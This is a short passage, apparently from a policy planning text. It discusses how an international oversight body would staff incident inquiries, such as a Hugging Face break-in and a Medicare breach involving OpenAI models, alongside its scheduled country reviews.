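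Incident inquiries are the hardest item to predict. The break-in at Hugging Face came only weeks after the Medicare breach and also involved OpenAI models, so one team could have examined both. But 20 separate inquiries in a year would take as much time as all the scheduled full reviews. The body should keep some assessors in reserve and agree in advance which cases come first. Otherwise members would have to decide during a crisis whether to postpone the review of one country to investigate another.
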